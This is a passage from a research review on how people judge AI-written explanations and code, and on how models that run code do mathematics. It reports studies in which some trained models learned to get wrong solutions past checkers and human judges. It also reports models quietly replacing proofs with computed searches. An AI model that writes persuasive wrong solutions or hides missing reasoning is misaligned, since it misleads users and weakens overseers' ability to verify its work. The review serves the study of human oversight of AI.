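| Arguments for and against the answer | 60.4% | 40.9% |

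The last column is the accepted-error rate. Half of the answers were wrong, so accepting all of them would have given a rate of 50%, and the best group only got it down to 40.9%. Each group made about 200 judgments, so chance could easily produce gaps of a few points between groups.

The explanations made people more willing to accept answers, including wrong ones. With the answer alone, participants accepted 61% of right answers and roughly 53% of wrong ones. Adding an argument for the answer raised these rates to 75% and roughly 58%. Arguments on both sides seem to have worked better, with participants accepting 68% of right answers and about 47% of wrong ones.

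A change of layout can have the same effect. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), 63 students judged AI answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, with at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw coloured highlights linking facts in the question to the places where the answer used them. These students took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 for students without highlights, and recognised 84% of the right answers, compared with 79%. But they caught only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72%.

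Whether the highlights help depends on the measure used. If 80% of a model's answers are right, then at the rates Nguyen and colleagues measured, highlights would raise the share of correct judgments by about one percentage point, but they would also raise the accepted-error rate from 8% to 12%. A user who mainly wants to avoid being misled would be better off without them.

Zhou and colleagues took the idea for their colour coding from this work. Nearly all the explanations in their experiment were wrong, so a push towards acceptance would have lowered scores. Scores went up, so the other features must have outweighed any such push. With a balanced set of questions, they could have seen whether students also became better at recognising correct explanations.

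Explanations may add little even for people who can judge an answer on their own. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 19 undergraduates on competition-style problems, after a screening test in which the students had to spot errors in AI solutions. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. With about 150 judgments in each condition, that gap is around four judgments, so the explanations made no clear difference.

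The rules of that experiment help explain why there is so little direct evidence on executable checks. Zhu and colleagues prohibited scratch paper, calculators, search engines and chatbots. Palod and colleagues also designed their experiment so that participants had no other way to verify an answer. These are good choices for measuring the effect of an explanation, but they exclude the tools a non-expert would use to test one.

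No controlled experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to compare how people judge AI mathematics with and without numbers or plots from executed code. Researchers have studied people judging AI-written programs and data analyses, and students writing proofs with a proof assistant, but those are different tasks.

### Whether better models make mistakes harder to see

Zhu and colleagues also ran much larger tests with AI models instead of humans as judges. The most accurate models tended to write the explanations that helped least in telling right answers from wrong ones. The drop in helpfulness was mostly on wrong answers.

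Zhu and colleagues traced part of this to training that teaches a model to produce the responses people prefer. For one small model, they looked at wrong answers to grade-school problems that the judges had accepted when shown no explanation. Explanations the model wrote before this training let the judges catch 72% of those errors, compared with 60% for explanations it wrote afterwards. The researchers suggest that the training makes all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

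How a model is trained can also affect how well people catch its mistakes. Kirchner and Chen (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models at OpenAI to write solutions to grade-school math problems for a smaller model to check. Some learned to write correct solutions that the checker would accept, and others learned to get wrong solutions past it. As training went on, the same kind of human judges, working under time pressure, became more accurate on the first group's solutions and less accurate on the second's. Planted mistakes like those in Zhou and colleagues' experiment may be easier to spot than the ones a current model makes by itself.

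Zhu and colleagues then tried to make explanations easier to judge. Changing their style or adding structure did not consistently help the AI judges. For mathematics, comparing an explanation with the model's other solutions and rewriting it to show any disagreement did help. The inconsistent benefit of adding structure seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that layout helps people, possibly because an AI judge doesn't lose its place in a long block of text and so gains less from a tidy layout. Both results are compatible with the idea that a check helps more when it adds information missing from the explanation, as the tile count does.

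### Learners who have other things to do

In all of these experiments, the participants' only task was to judge the answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for help is usually trying to learn something or finish a piece of work, and may not think about mistakes.

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied this more realistic situation. They built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and made it give specific wrong answers. The 177 participants worked through practice problems and could use an online textbook and search engines at any time. Every chatbot response had a button for reporting a problem, and participants earned a small bonus for using it well.

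Participants had, on average, only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the university's account of the work. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. The comparison was not fully randomized, but differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

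Prose readers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment found the faulty step 66% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with the one from the statistics experiment, but the learners there had several disadvantages. The subject was new to many of them, and they had practice problems to finish. Some checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which gives a beginner little protection. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. Participants who trusted it less correctly reported its errors more often.

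The participants had ways to verify the answers and a reason to do so, but they mostly missed the errors anyway. This is discouraging for any check that the user has to ask for. A chatbot that ran a check by default and showed any mismatch next to its answer would at least not depend on the learner suspecting an error. Nobody seems to have tested that with learners.

In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) changed how the chatbot wrote. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, but did not lead them to consult other resources more. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty made learners less likely to adopt its wrong answers, with mixed effects on how much they learned. Because the uncertainty was constant, learners could not use it to tell which answers were wrong, and could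 only trust all of them less. A check that passes most answers and fails some could be more useful, provided most of the answers it fails are actually wrong.

The amount of error matters too. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, each working on twelve mathematics problems. Three groups received AI feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, and the fourth received none. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still learned more than those who got none. They were also more confused and spent longer on the problems, and Steinbach and colleagues think these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant improvement from the first test to the last. Learners who already knew more were better at recognising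 wrong feedback, so beginners again have the least protection.

Telling people that a system makes mistakes changes what they do, though not always usefully. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) tested a warning on 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were practising linear equations. Some read that the tutor could make mistakes, while the others read only that they should read its messages carefully. The warned students asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others, but made about as many errors of their own as the others did.

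Maddox never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether the warning helped students catch one. But the extra hints came from Maddox, the tutor the students had just learned not to rely on. An adult who doubts a chatbot's explanation and asks the chatbot to explain again does much the same thing.

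## Studies of people judging code that AI wrote

An executable check gives the user a second piece of AI work to judge. A borrower who receives twenty lines of Python and the word "passed" still has to work out what the code tested and what its output means. The closest evidence on how well people do this comes from studies of AI-written programs and data analyses. In those studies the code was the product, not a test of an explanation, but people still had to decide whether it did what it should.

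A model can show its user the source code, a plain-language description of it, or its output on particular inputs. Non-programmers get little from source code, so a check meant for them depends on the description and the output.

### Descriptions in place of code

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), an AI model analysed 27 weeks of sales data for an imaginary television company and described its methods and results. Each of the eight analyses had at least one known flaw. The researchers edited the descriptions where necessary to match the code, then gave them, without the code, to ten marketing and sales professionals who had never worked in programming or data science.

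The participants had good reason to be suspicious, because a highlighted note on each task warned them that the AI often made mistakes. They also had to restate the AI's methods in their own words, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

Even so, the ten participants caught no flaw consistently, and all of them missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. Technical language only partly explains this, since about 70% of the flaws they reported involved technical content. Most overlooked that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays, something marketing people know about. They noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. Some of their objections were also mistaken. For example, one participant wanted more data for testing the model than for training it, the reverse of normal practice.

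In a second survey, 18 participants saw new AI analyses laid out as separate steps. For half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternative methods. The steps helped most clearly on a question about the best price between $800 and $1,200, where the AI had tried only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this with the steps alone, compared with four of nine who also saw alternatives and five of ten in the first survey. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. With groups this small, it is hard to say which layout is better.

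Virk and Liu concluded that business professionals cannot reliably verify such analyses on their own. Every analysis in the surveys was flawed, so the surveys could not measure how often participants would object to a correct one. Several participants wanted something more concrete than a description, and a chief marketing officer complained that there was "no data or illustration to back up the results."

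### Analysts who could see the data

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professional analysts check AI analyses. The analysts could see the description, the code and tables of the data at each stage. Thirteen of them were at most "somewhat comfortable" with programming.

The analysts usually began by following the AI's procedure and turned to the data when something looked wrong. The data sometimes exposed mistakes that were easy to miss in the procedure. For instance, the AI's list of top-rated Nivea products left out the brand "Nivea Men", which one analyst spotted in the product table. Another checked whether a column of percentages added up to 100, which requires no programming.

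But the description could also mislead. In one task, the AI was supposed to count the different products that customers bought in November and later returned, but it counted units. One analyst used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, then accepted the result because it matched. A borrower who trusts code that only repeats the calculation in the explanation makes the same mistake.

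Gu and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can describe how analysts check but not how much the tables helped.

### Watching the program run

Live programming shows a program's values line by line as it runs. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues tested it with 17 programmers. Eight had the live display. The other nine could also run the code, but had to add print statements to see intermediate values.

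In one task, the program had to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text and settle ties alphabetically. None of the five AI suggestions was correct. An invented example shows why the final output is not enough. In "gtgtagag", the pairs "gt" and "ag" both appear twice, so the answer should be "ag". A faulty program might produce these values:

```
counts = {'gt': 2, 'tg': 1, 'ta': 1, 'ag': 2, 'ga': 1}
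answer = 'gt'
```

The answer looks reasonable on its own, but the counts show the tie. Five of the eight programmers with the live display found the problem from intermediate values like these. Three people in the other group accepted a faulty program. One of them had relied on a comment saying that the code settled ties alphabetically, which it did not.

In a second task, three people without the display ran out of time before they could judge the suggestions. All six failures were in the group without the display, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant on either task (p = 0.206).

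Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, found a clearer benefit from concrete examples. They asked 15 programmers to pick the correct program from five AI suggestions, and 40% of the attempts succeeded. Success rose to 84% when an assistant first proposed test cases, each with an input and an expected output, and asked the programmers whether the cases were right. The assistant then removed any program that conflicted with their answers, so the gain came partly from having fewer programs to judge.

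When the programmers had to supply the expected output themselves, their success rate was 64%, not significantly better than 40%. One test asked for the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that was missing from 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone shown the proposed answer, 0, correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. On another task, however, everyone rejected two wrong proposals.

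### Outputs for people who cannot read the code

The most encouraging result for non-programmers comes from *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022). The participants were 11 university students who were not computer scientists and had never used SQL, a language for querying databases. They judged AI-written SQL programs without seeing them. For each question, the system built a tiny database, ran several candidate programs on it and asked the students which output was right.

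Suppose the question asks for the first names of students who own both a cat and a dog. A faulty program lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns the names that appear on both lists. If Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, the program returns "Alice". A person can see that this is wrong without reading any code.

With the students' answers, the system chose the correct program for 75% of 240 questions. The AI model's first choice was correct for 59%, and the database experts who had originally written the programs also got 75%. The students' individual answers were right only 72% of the time, but the system combined answers from two or three people with the model's own estimates, which is help a lone user doesn't have.

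The databases were also unusually good test cases. The system searched for inputs on which the candidate programs disagreed, then shrank them to about eight records on average. The other studies differ in what people saw and who chose the inputs:

| Study | Participants | What they could see | Who chose the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virk and Liu | Non-programmers | Description of methods and results | Researchers |
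| Gu and colleagues | Analysts with mixed coding skills | Description, code and data | Researchers |
| Ferdowsi and colleagues | Programmers | Code and output | Researchers; participants could add more |
| Fakhoury and colleagues | Programmers | Code and output | Assistant; participants could add more |
| Zhong and colleagues | Students new to SQL | Output | System |

None of these studies let non-programmers choose inputs and see the code's output. Non-programmers might do badly at this, because inputs that reveal bugs are hard to find. In Fakhoury and colleagues' study, two of the programmers who worked without proposed tests wrote their own, but none of those tests exposed the bug.

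The wrong loan rule shows the difficulty, because it gives the correct payment in the cases with obvious answers that a borrower would naturally try, such as an interest-free loan or a one-month loan. The usual correct formula produces an error on the interest-free loan, so this test would make the wrong rule look better. A two-month loan exposes the mistake, because the rule gives payments of 6,060.15 dollars, which leave a balance of about −30.30 dollars. The user could follow that calculation by hand, but would first have to think of trying a two-month loan.

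### Feeling informed and performing better

Code can also crash and show the user an error message. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether AI rewrites make these messages more useful. They gave 103 people who knew some Python a short faulty program and up to three attempts to repair it. Each person saw Python's own message, a concise AI rewrite with a hint, or a longer AI explanation of the likely cause.

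| Message | Repaired, less skilled group | Repaired, more skilled group | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's own | 46% | 68% | 416 seconds |
| Concise rewrite | 54% | 82% | 325 seconds |
| Longer explanation | 42% | 90% | 424 seconds |

People found the concise rewrite clearer and less demanding than Python's message, but neither rewrite led to a statistically significant improvement in repairs or time. The longer explanations were meant to help less experienced programmers, but the less skilled group did about as well without them.

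Rewriting the messages may still help. Across both skill groups, people repaired 60% of the programs with Python's message and 71% to 73% with a rewrite, but with about 35 people per message, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of nearly 30 percentage points or more. The experiment does show that people can rate a message much more highly with only a small or uncertain improvement in how many programs they repair.

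The rewrites may have helped most where they added information. For one program, Python's message pointed to the wrong line, while the rewrites identified the right one. In the more skilled group, two of the six people who saw Python's message repaired the program, compared with nine of the eleven who saw a rewrite. These numbers are too small to be conclusive.

Confidence can also be a poor guide to how carefully someone has checked. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts in which researchers who program each described one task they had done with AI. About 53% of the usable accounts mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 1% mentioned checking the mathematics by hand. The researchers' confidence in their evaluation had no reliable relation to which checks they reported, or how many. It depended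 more on how much they trusted the tool and themselves. They may have done checks they didn't report.

Several people treated looking at a plot as enough to check it, and one wrote of generated plots, "I probably accept it immediately." Looking is a reasonable way to check colours and labels, but the same person could easily look at a plot of the harmonic series and wrongly conclude that it converges.

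People who used AI for mathematical or scientific computing tended to be more careful. Only 7 of 59 relied solely on running the code, and some compared the output with textbook examples or their own calculations. One described a function with "heavy math that I didn't fully understand" and tested only whether it returned the expected results. This person could program but could not judge the mathematics, much like a non-expert who uses Python code to check an AI's explanation.

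*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed non-developers, novice developers and professionals about "vibe coding", which means building software mainly by prompting an AI. It reports that all three groups were aware of the code's limitations but differed in their ability to deal with them. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 informal sources, found that people often skipped testing or asked the AI to check its own work.

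### Whether a visible check creates false trust

A check may make a user trust an explanation more, even if the check tests nothing relevant. Research on explanations makes this a serious worry. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight factual questions each and showed them AI answers, half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

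| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 54% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 51% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 48% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 49% |

The study deliberately used questions that most people get wrong, so participants often found the wrong answers more convincing. Explanations made people agree more, and feel more confident, with both right and wrong answers. People accepted more wrong answers in total, but the accepted-error rate, calculated here from the agreement figures, fell slightly because agreement with right answers rose more.

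Sources had a better effect, reducing agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. But most of that reduction disappeared when an explanation accompanied the sources. This matters for executable checks because a chatbot will usually show the check beside a fluent explanation.

People were also more sceptical when an explanation contradicted itself. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Most people still accepted the contradictory answers, so a chatbot that only prints two conflicting numbers may not stop people from accepting a wrong answer.

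*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation helps if it makes errors easy to see. In the condition with the most obvious explanation, participants never followed the AI when it was wrong, though this result needs to be confirmed with more people. Ordinary written explanations worked less well. The tile count for the bathroom could make a mistake similarly obvious if the chatbot pointed out that the count conflicts with the explanation.

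That reply depends on the check being able to show that the explanation is wrong. The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real and mostly accurate, so they could expose a wrong answer. If code repeats the explanation's mistake, its output will match the explanation, as will output that a model invents without running the code. The results on explanations suggest that users would then accept more wrong answers than with no check, but no experiment appears to have measured how many more.

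## Benchmark experiments on models that use code to do mathematics

When a chatbot runs code while answering, it may use the output to notice and correct a mistake before the user sees the answer. Benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers, let researchers count how often this helps. Models usually get more answers right when they run code, though some improve only slightly. The effect on the reasoning that accompanies those answers is harder to measure, and some evidence suggests that the reasoning gets worse.

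### How a model works with code

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. A model with a code interpreter can write a block of code and pause while the interpreter runs it and adds the output to the text. The model then continues from the text, which now includes the output, and can repeat this process many times in one answer.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, give an example from an early system of this kind. A bus comes every 20 minutes, starting at 5:13 a.m., and Jerry reaches the stop at 8:35. How long is the wait? The model's first program printed −311. The model wrote that a waiting time cannot be negative, changed the code and got 331, which is impossible for a bus that comes every 20 minutes. After getting 331 a second time, it started again with a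 calculation like this one:

```python
minutes = 3 * 60 + 22      # from 5:13 to 8:35
print(20 - minutes % 20)   # 20 minus the time since the last bus
```

This prints 18, the right answer. The model recovered because −311 and 331 are absurd. If the first program had printed a plausible but wrong answer such as 12, nothing in the output would have given the model a reason to check it.

Code also can't correct a mistake that the model makes before running it. Another problem asks for the sum of the digits of 4321/(5⁷ × 2⁸) written as a decimal. In one attempt, the model factored 4321 incorrectly in its prose and copied the wrong factors into the program. The program's arithmetic was correct, but it printed 18 instead of 14.

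Running the code matters far more than writing it. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (2026) tested these separately on 40 algorithmic tasks. Models that reasoned in code and then worked out the output themselves did only 0.15 percentage points better than models that reasoned in prose. When a computer ran the code, the advantage over prose was 31.6 points. The gain may be smaller on other mathematics, since algorithmic tasks suit computers unusually well. But a chatbot that writes code and predicts its output probably does little better than one that writes prose, even though its answer looks much better tested.

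### Asking a model to verify its own answer

Zhou, Wang and colleagues then added a request to the prompt: "please verify your answer using code interpreter." If the check failed, the model was supposed to correct its solution and check again. They report a rise from 53.9% to 84.3% on MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school competitions. That figure combines three changes:

| Method | Score on MATH | Gain in points |
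|---|---|---|
| Best earlier GPT-4 result, no code | 53.90% | |
| GPT-4 with a code interpreter | 69.69% | 15.79 |
| The same, with the request to verify | 73.54% | 3.85 |
| The same, with a vote over 16 attempts | 84.32% | 10.78 |

About half of the gain came with the code interpreter and only an eighth with the request to verify. The rest came from solving each problem 16 times and taking a vote that gave more weight to answers that passed their check. The gain that came with the interpreter doesn't isolate the effect of code, because the earlier result used a different version of GPT-4 and a different prompting technique. In a fairer comparison on the newer version, allowing a single block of code raised the score by 6.9 points over allowing none.

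Asking the same model to verify its answers in prose lowered the score by 0.4 points, so the check had to use code to help. Code checks helped most in number theory, where they added 8.4 points, and least in prealgebra and geometry, where they added less than one. The model already got most prealgebra problems right. Zhou, Wang and colleagues suspect that the gain in geometry was small because the problems often call for pictures.

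For a user, the results of the checks matter more than the score. About 4% of the answers that passed their check were wrong (the accepted-error rate), compared with around 26% of all answers. The answers that passed probably came from easier problems on average, so a pass on a hard problem deserves less trust than the 4% rate suggests. About a fifth of the right answers with a clear verdict had failed their check. Some of these failures were not false alarms, because the model sometimes corrected an answer after a failed check and did not test the new one.

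One problem shows how much checks can vary in quality. It gives three points in space, A, B and C, and asks for the angle at B, which is 120°. In one attempt, the model found 120° and checked it by putting it back into the formula it had come from. The check passed, but 60° would have passed too. The model got 60° in two other attempts because it used the arrow from A to B instead of the one from B to A.

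In one of those two attempts, the model checked its answer of 60° with a different method, using the triangle's side lengths, and the check failed. The model attributed the mismatch to the direction of the arrows and kept the wrong answer. A user who saw the failed check and disregarded the model's explanation would have had good reason to reject 60°.

### Programs as filters on written solutions

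In Toh, Ghosal and Poria's *Not All Votes Count!* (2024), the model cannot excuse a failed check, because a fixed rule decides what to keep. The method has four steps:

1. A model writes 16 solutions to a problem in ordinary prose.
2. A second model turns each solution into a Python program.
3. A computer runs each program and discards the solution if the two answers differ.
4. The most common answer among the remaining solutions wins. If none remain, all 16 vote.

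In one solution, a model added $4.20, $9.45 and $1.35 and wrote $15.10. The program calculated $15.00, so the solution did not count.

Toh and colleagues tested this method on 13 small models. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 41.3% with an ordinary vote to 59.5%. Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model of similar size, rose only from 92.6% to 93.2% because it made few mistakes to begin with. On competition problems, where GPT-4o wrote the programs, gains ranged from 1.0 to 9.4 points. GPT-4o was much stronger than the models it was checking, so it may have fixed some of their mistakes while translating their solutions into programs.

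A separate test of the filter alone used 5,000 solutions. The program agreed with 97.3% of the correct solutions and 33.9% of the wrong ones. If 80% of explanations were correct, a filter with those rates would lower the error rate from 20% before filtering to 8% among accepted explanations. If 98% were correct, the error rate would fall from 2% to 0.7%, but two of every three explanations the filter rejected would be correct.

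A third of the wrong solutions passed because the program follows the solution it translates, so it can easily repeat a misreading of the problem. Toh and colleagues examined 50 problems that one model got wrong both with the ordinary vote and with the filter. Among the wrong solutions from the ordinary vote, 20% contained calculation errors. With the filter, none did, but 82% were based on a misunderstanding of the problem and 18% left out a step.

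### Writing the whole solution as a program

*SymCode* (Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, 2025) prompts the model to answer with a single Python script instead of a prose solution. The script uses SymPy, a computer algebra library. Comments explain each step, and assertions test the result by stopping the program if a stated condition is false. An extended version, SymCode+, gives the model any error message and a few chances to repair the script.

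The results for GPT-5-nano, the strongest of the three models they tested, were:

| Benchmark | Step-by-step prose | Best prose method | SymCode | SymCode+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 63.2% | 68.0% | 76.8% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 51.6% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 65.0% |

SymCode's gain of "up to 13.6 percentage points" is over step-by-step prose on OlympiadBench. Compared with the best prose method, SymCode gained 8.8 points on OlympiadBench and lost slightly on the easier MATH-500. Llama 3.2, which was weaker at coding, also did worse on OlympiadBench with SymCode than with prose until it could repair its scripts.

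Most of the benefit seems to have come from exact calculation. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues removed features cumulatively and measured the score on 60 problems from the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The score fell from 65.0% to 61.7% without the repairs, to 58.5% without the assertions as well, and to 48.3% when ordinary numerical code also replaced the exact algebra. The assertions therefore accounted for about two problems out of 60, and the exact algebra for about six.

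An example script suggests why the assertions did so little. A triangle has sides AB = 4, BC = 6 and AC = 8, with squares built outward on AB and BC. Each square has one other side that starts at B, and the problem is to find the distance between the far ends of those two sides. GPT-5-nano's script correctly gave 2√10, about 6.3, but its assertions only confirmed that C was 8 from A and 6 from B. A script that drew the second square on the wrong side of BC would have printed 8 and passed the same assertions. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues warn that a script can run without failing simply because its assertions are weak.

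On the AIME problems, arithmetic mistakes made up 41.4% of GPT-5-nano's errors with the best prose method. With SymCode, 56.2% of the errors were misread problems and 31.3% were misuses of the programming library. Misusing the library often crashes the program, which even a non-expert can see, but a misread problem usually produces a normal-looking answer.

### What code adds for stronger models

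These gains do not reliably predict how much code would help a current model. Code adds little when a model already gets nearly everything right, as with Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems and GPT-5-nano on MATH-500. GPT-6 Astra's 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath leaves almost no room for improvement on that benchmark, although the model may have reached that score partly by running code.

Code can still help a great deal when a task needs long, exact computation, as it did in the 2026 experiment on algorithmic tasks. In 2025 tests on hard competition problems, its effect varied widely between models. With code, o4-mini gained 19.3 points, GPT-5 gained 4.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 0.3 and GPT-4.1-mini lost 1.3. A user therefore can't assume that switching on the code interpreter makes a wrong answer much less likely.

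### Computation in place of argument

Those four figures come from *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025), which also examined how using code affects the models' reasoning. The researchers collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not enough, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without a code interpreter.

The researchers judged the reasoning only in solutions with the right final answer. They counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing from each solution. They also had GPT-5 compare a model's two solutions to the same problem, one with code and one without, and choose the one with fewer errors.

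| Model | Right answers, without → with code | Reference steps missing, without → with code | GPT-5 preferred the solution without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 54.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 52.7% |
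| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 41.3% |
| Average | 37.8% → 43.3% | 46.2% → 48.8% | 52.4% |

On average, the models got more answers right with code but left out slightly more of the reasoning. Arithmetic errors became less common, while logical errors, unjustified assumptions and unsuitable strategies became more common in nearly all cases. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this "Tool-Induced Myopia", meaning that the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute.

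In one example, the task is to find every set of six consecutive positive whole numbers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. The numbers 1 to 6 work, because 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program that tried starting numbers up to a limit and found three sets. The model then concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions."

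They are the only solutions, but a search with a limit cannot prove that for all whole numbers. A short argument would have made the search a complete proof. If the smallest number is n, the two products that are added come to more than 2n², while the third is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). From n = 11 onwards, 2n² is larger than (n + 4)(n + 5), so the program only needs to try the first ten starting numbers.

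In another example, the missing argument is harder to notice. A "lame king" moves like a chess king but never straight up or down. The problem is to find how many squares it can visit on a 7 × 7 board without repeating one. o4-mini gave the right answer, 43, but to rule out a longer path it referred to a "sharper" counting argument that it never gave.

The king can visit at most 43 squares because every move takes it to a neighbouring column, so it alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns have 21 squares, so it can visit at most 22 in the odd ones. A non-expert could have followed this argument, but had little chance of noticing that o4-mini's version was missing its main step.

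Output from weaker models often contained phrases such as "systematic checks show", which gave some warning that computed results had replaced the argument. GPT-5 tended to make this substitution without mentioning it, so the absence of such phrases does not show that the argument is intact.

### How strong the evidence is

On average, solutions written without code lacked 46.2% of the reference steps, and using code raised that share by only 2.6 percentage points. A missing step isn't always a flaw, since a correct solution may use a different method from the reference.

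There may also be a selection effect. o4-mini solved 64.4% of the problems with code and 45.1% without it, and the additional problems it solved were probably harder. If Fatahi Bayat and colleagues counted missing steps across all correct answers in each condition, the set with code contained more hard problems, on which a model is likely to leave out more steps even without code.

GPT-5's comparisons avoid that problem because both solutions are to the same question. But two models went against the pattern. For o4-mini the result was close to a tie, and for Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 clearly preferred the solutions with code. These two models also improved most in accuracy. GPT-5 preferred solutions without code by the widest margin for GPT-4.1-mini, and code made that model slightly less accurate. By this measure, the models whose accuracy improved most do not seem to have reasoned worse when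 they used code.

Using GPT-5 as the judge is a weakness, because it also selected the problems and was one of the seven models tested. When two of the researchers checked a sample, they both agreed with 76% of GPT-5's decisions that code was useful but not enough. A separate scoring model, which rates individual steps, also gave lower marks to solutions with code, 71.1% compared with 76.7%. But it rated GPT-4.1-mini far above GPT-5, which suggests it does not judge long solutions well.

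The researchers also read some solutions themselves and found computation used in place of argument in 54.3% of them. This is the most direct evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is, because the sample was chosen from solutions that GPT-5 had judged worse than the version without code and that the scoring model had marked as faulty. From these, the researchers took the ten per model with the most missing steps. The rate among ordinary solutions must be lower, perhaps much lower.

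Solutions that used code more often also tended to have more missing steps. This does not prove that the extra code caused the gaps, because harder problems probably lead a model to run more code and also need longer arguments. But the judge's preference for solutions without code also generally grew with code use, which difficulty alone would not explain as easily.

### Telling the model to treat results as hints

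Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried a remedy that any user could copy, adding a sentence after each problem that told GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results only as helpful hints and to derive the solution by mathematical reasoning. They also retrained the model on pairs of solutions with the same answer, teaching it to prefer the one with a fuller argument.

| GPT-4.1 | Right answers | Reference steps missing | Preferred to ordinary use of code | Score for individual steps |
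|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 24.6% | 48.1% | 54.4% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary use of code | 27.0% | 49.9% | | 85.9% |
| Code as hints | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| Retrained | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3% |

The extra sentence lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, or 19 problems in 1,000, which was most of the 2.4 points that code had added. Some of this drop may be chance. GPT-5 chose the new solutions over the ordinary ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but it chose solutions written without code slightly more often than that, and the score for individual steps fell. For getting better arguments from this model, switching the interpreter off worked at least as well as adding the sentence.

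Retraining worked better on most measures, but an ordinary user can't do it. A user could instead ask separately for a computed answer and for an argument written without code, then compare the two. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did not test this, but it would at least keep the more accurate computed answer and make it easier to see whether the argument reaches the same conclusion on its own.

### Programs that reach the answer without the mathematics

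A model's code may contain no more reasoning than its prose. In *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025) sorted programs into six classes by how they reach an answer. Three of the classes are grounded in mathematics and three are not. The published version, *Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics*, calls the two groups sound and unsound.

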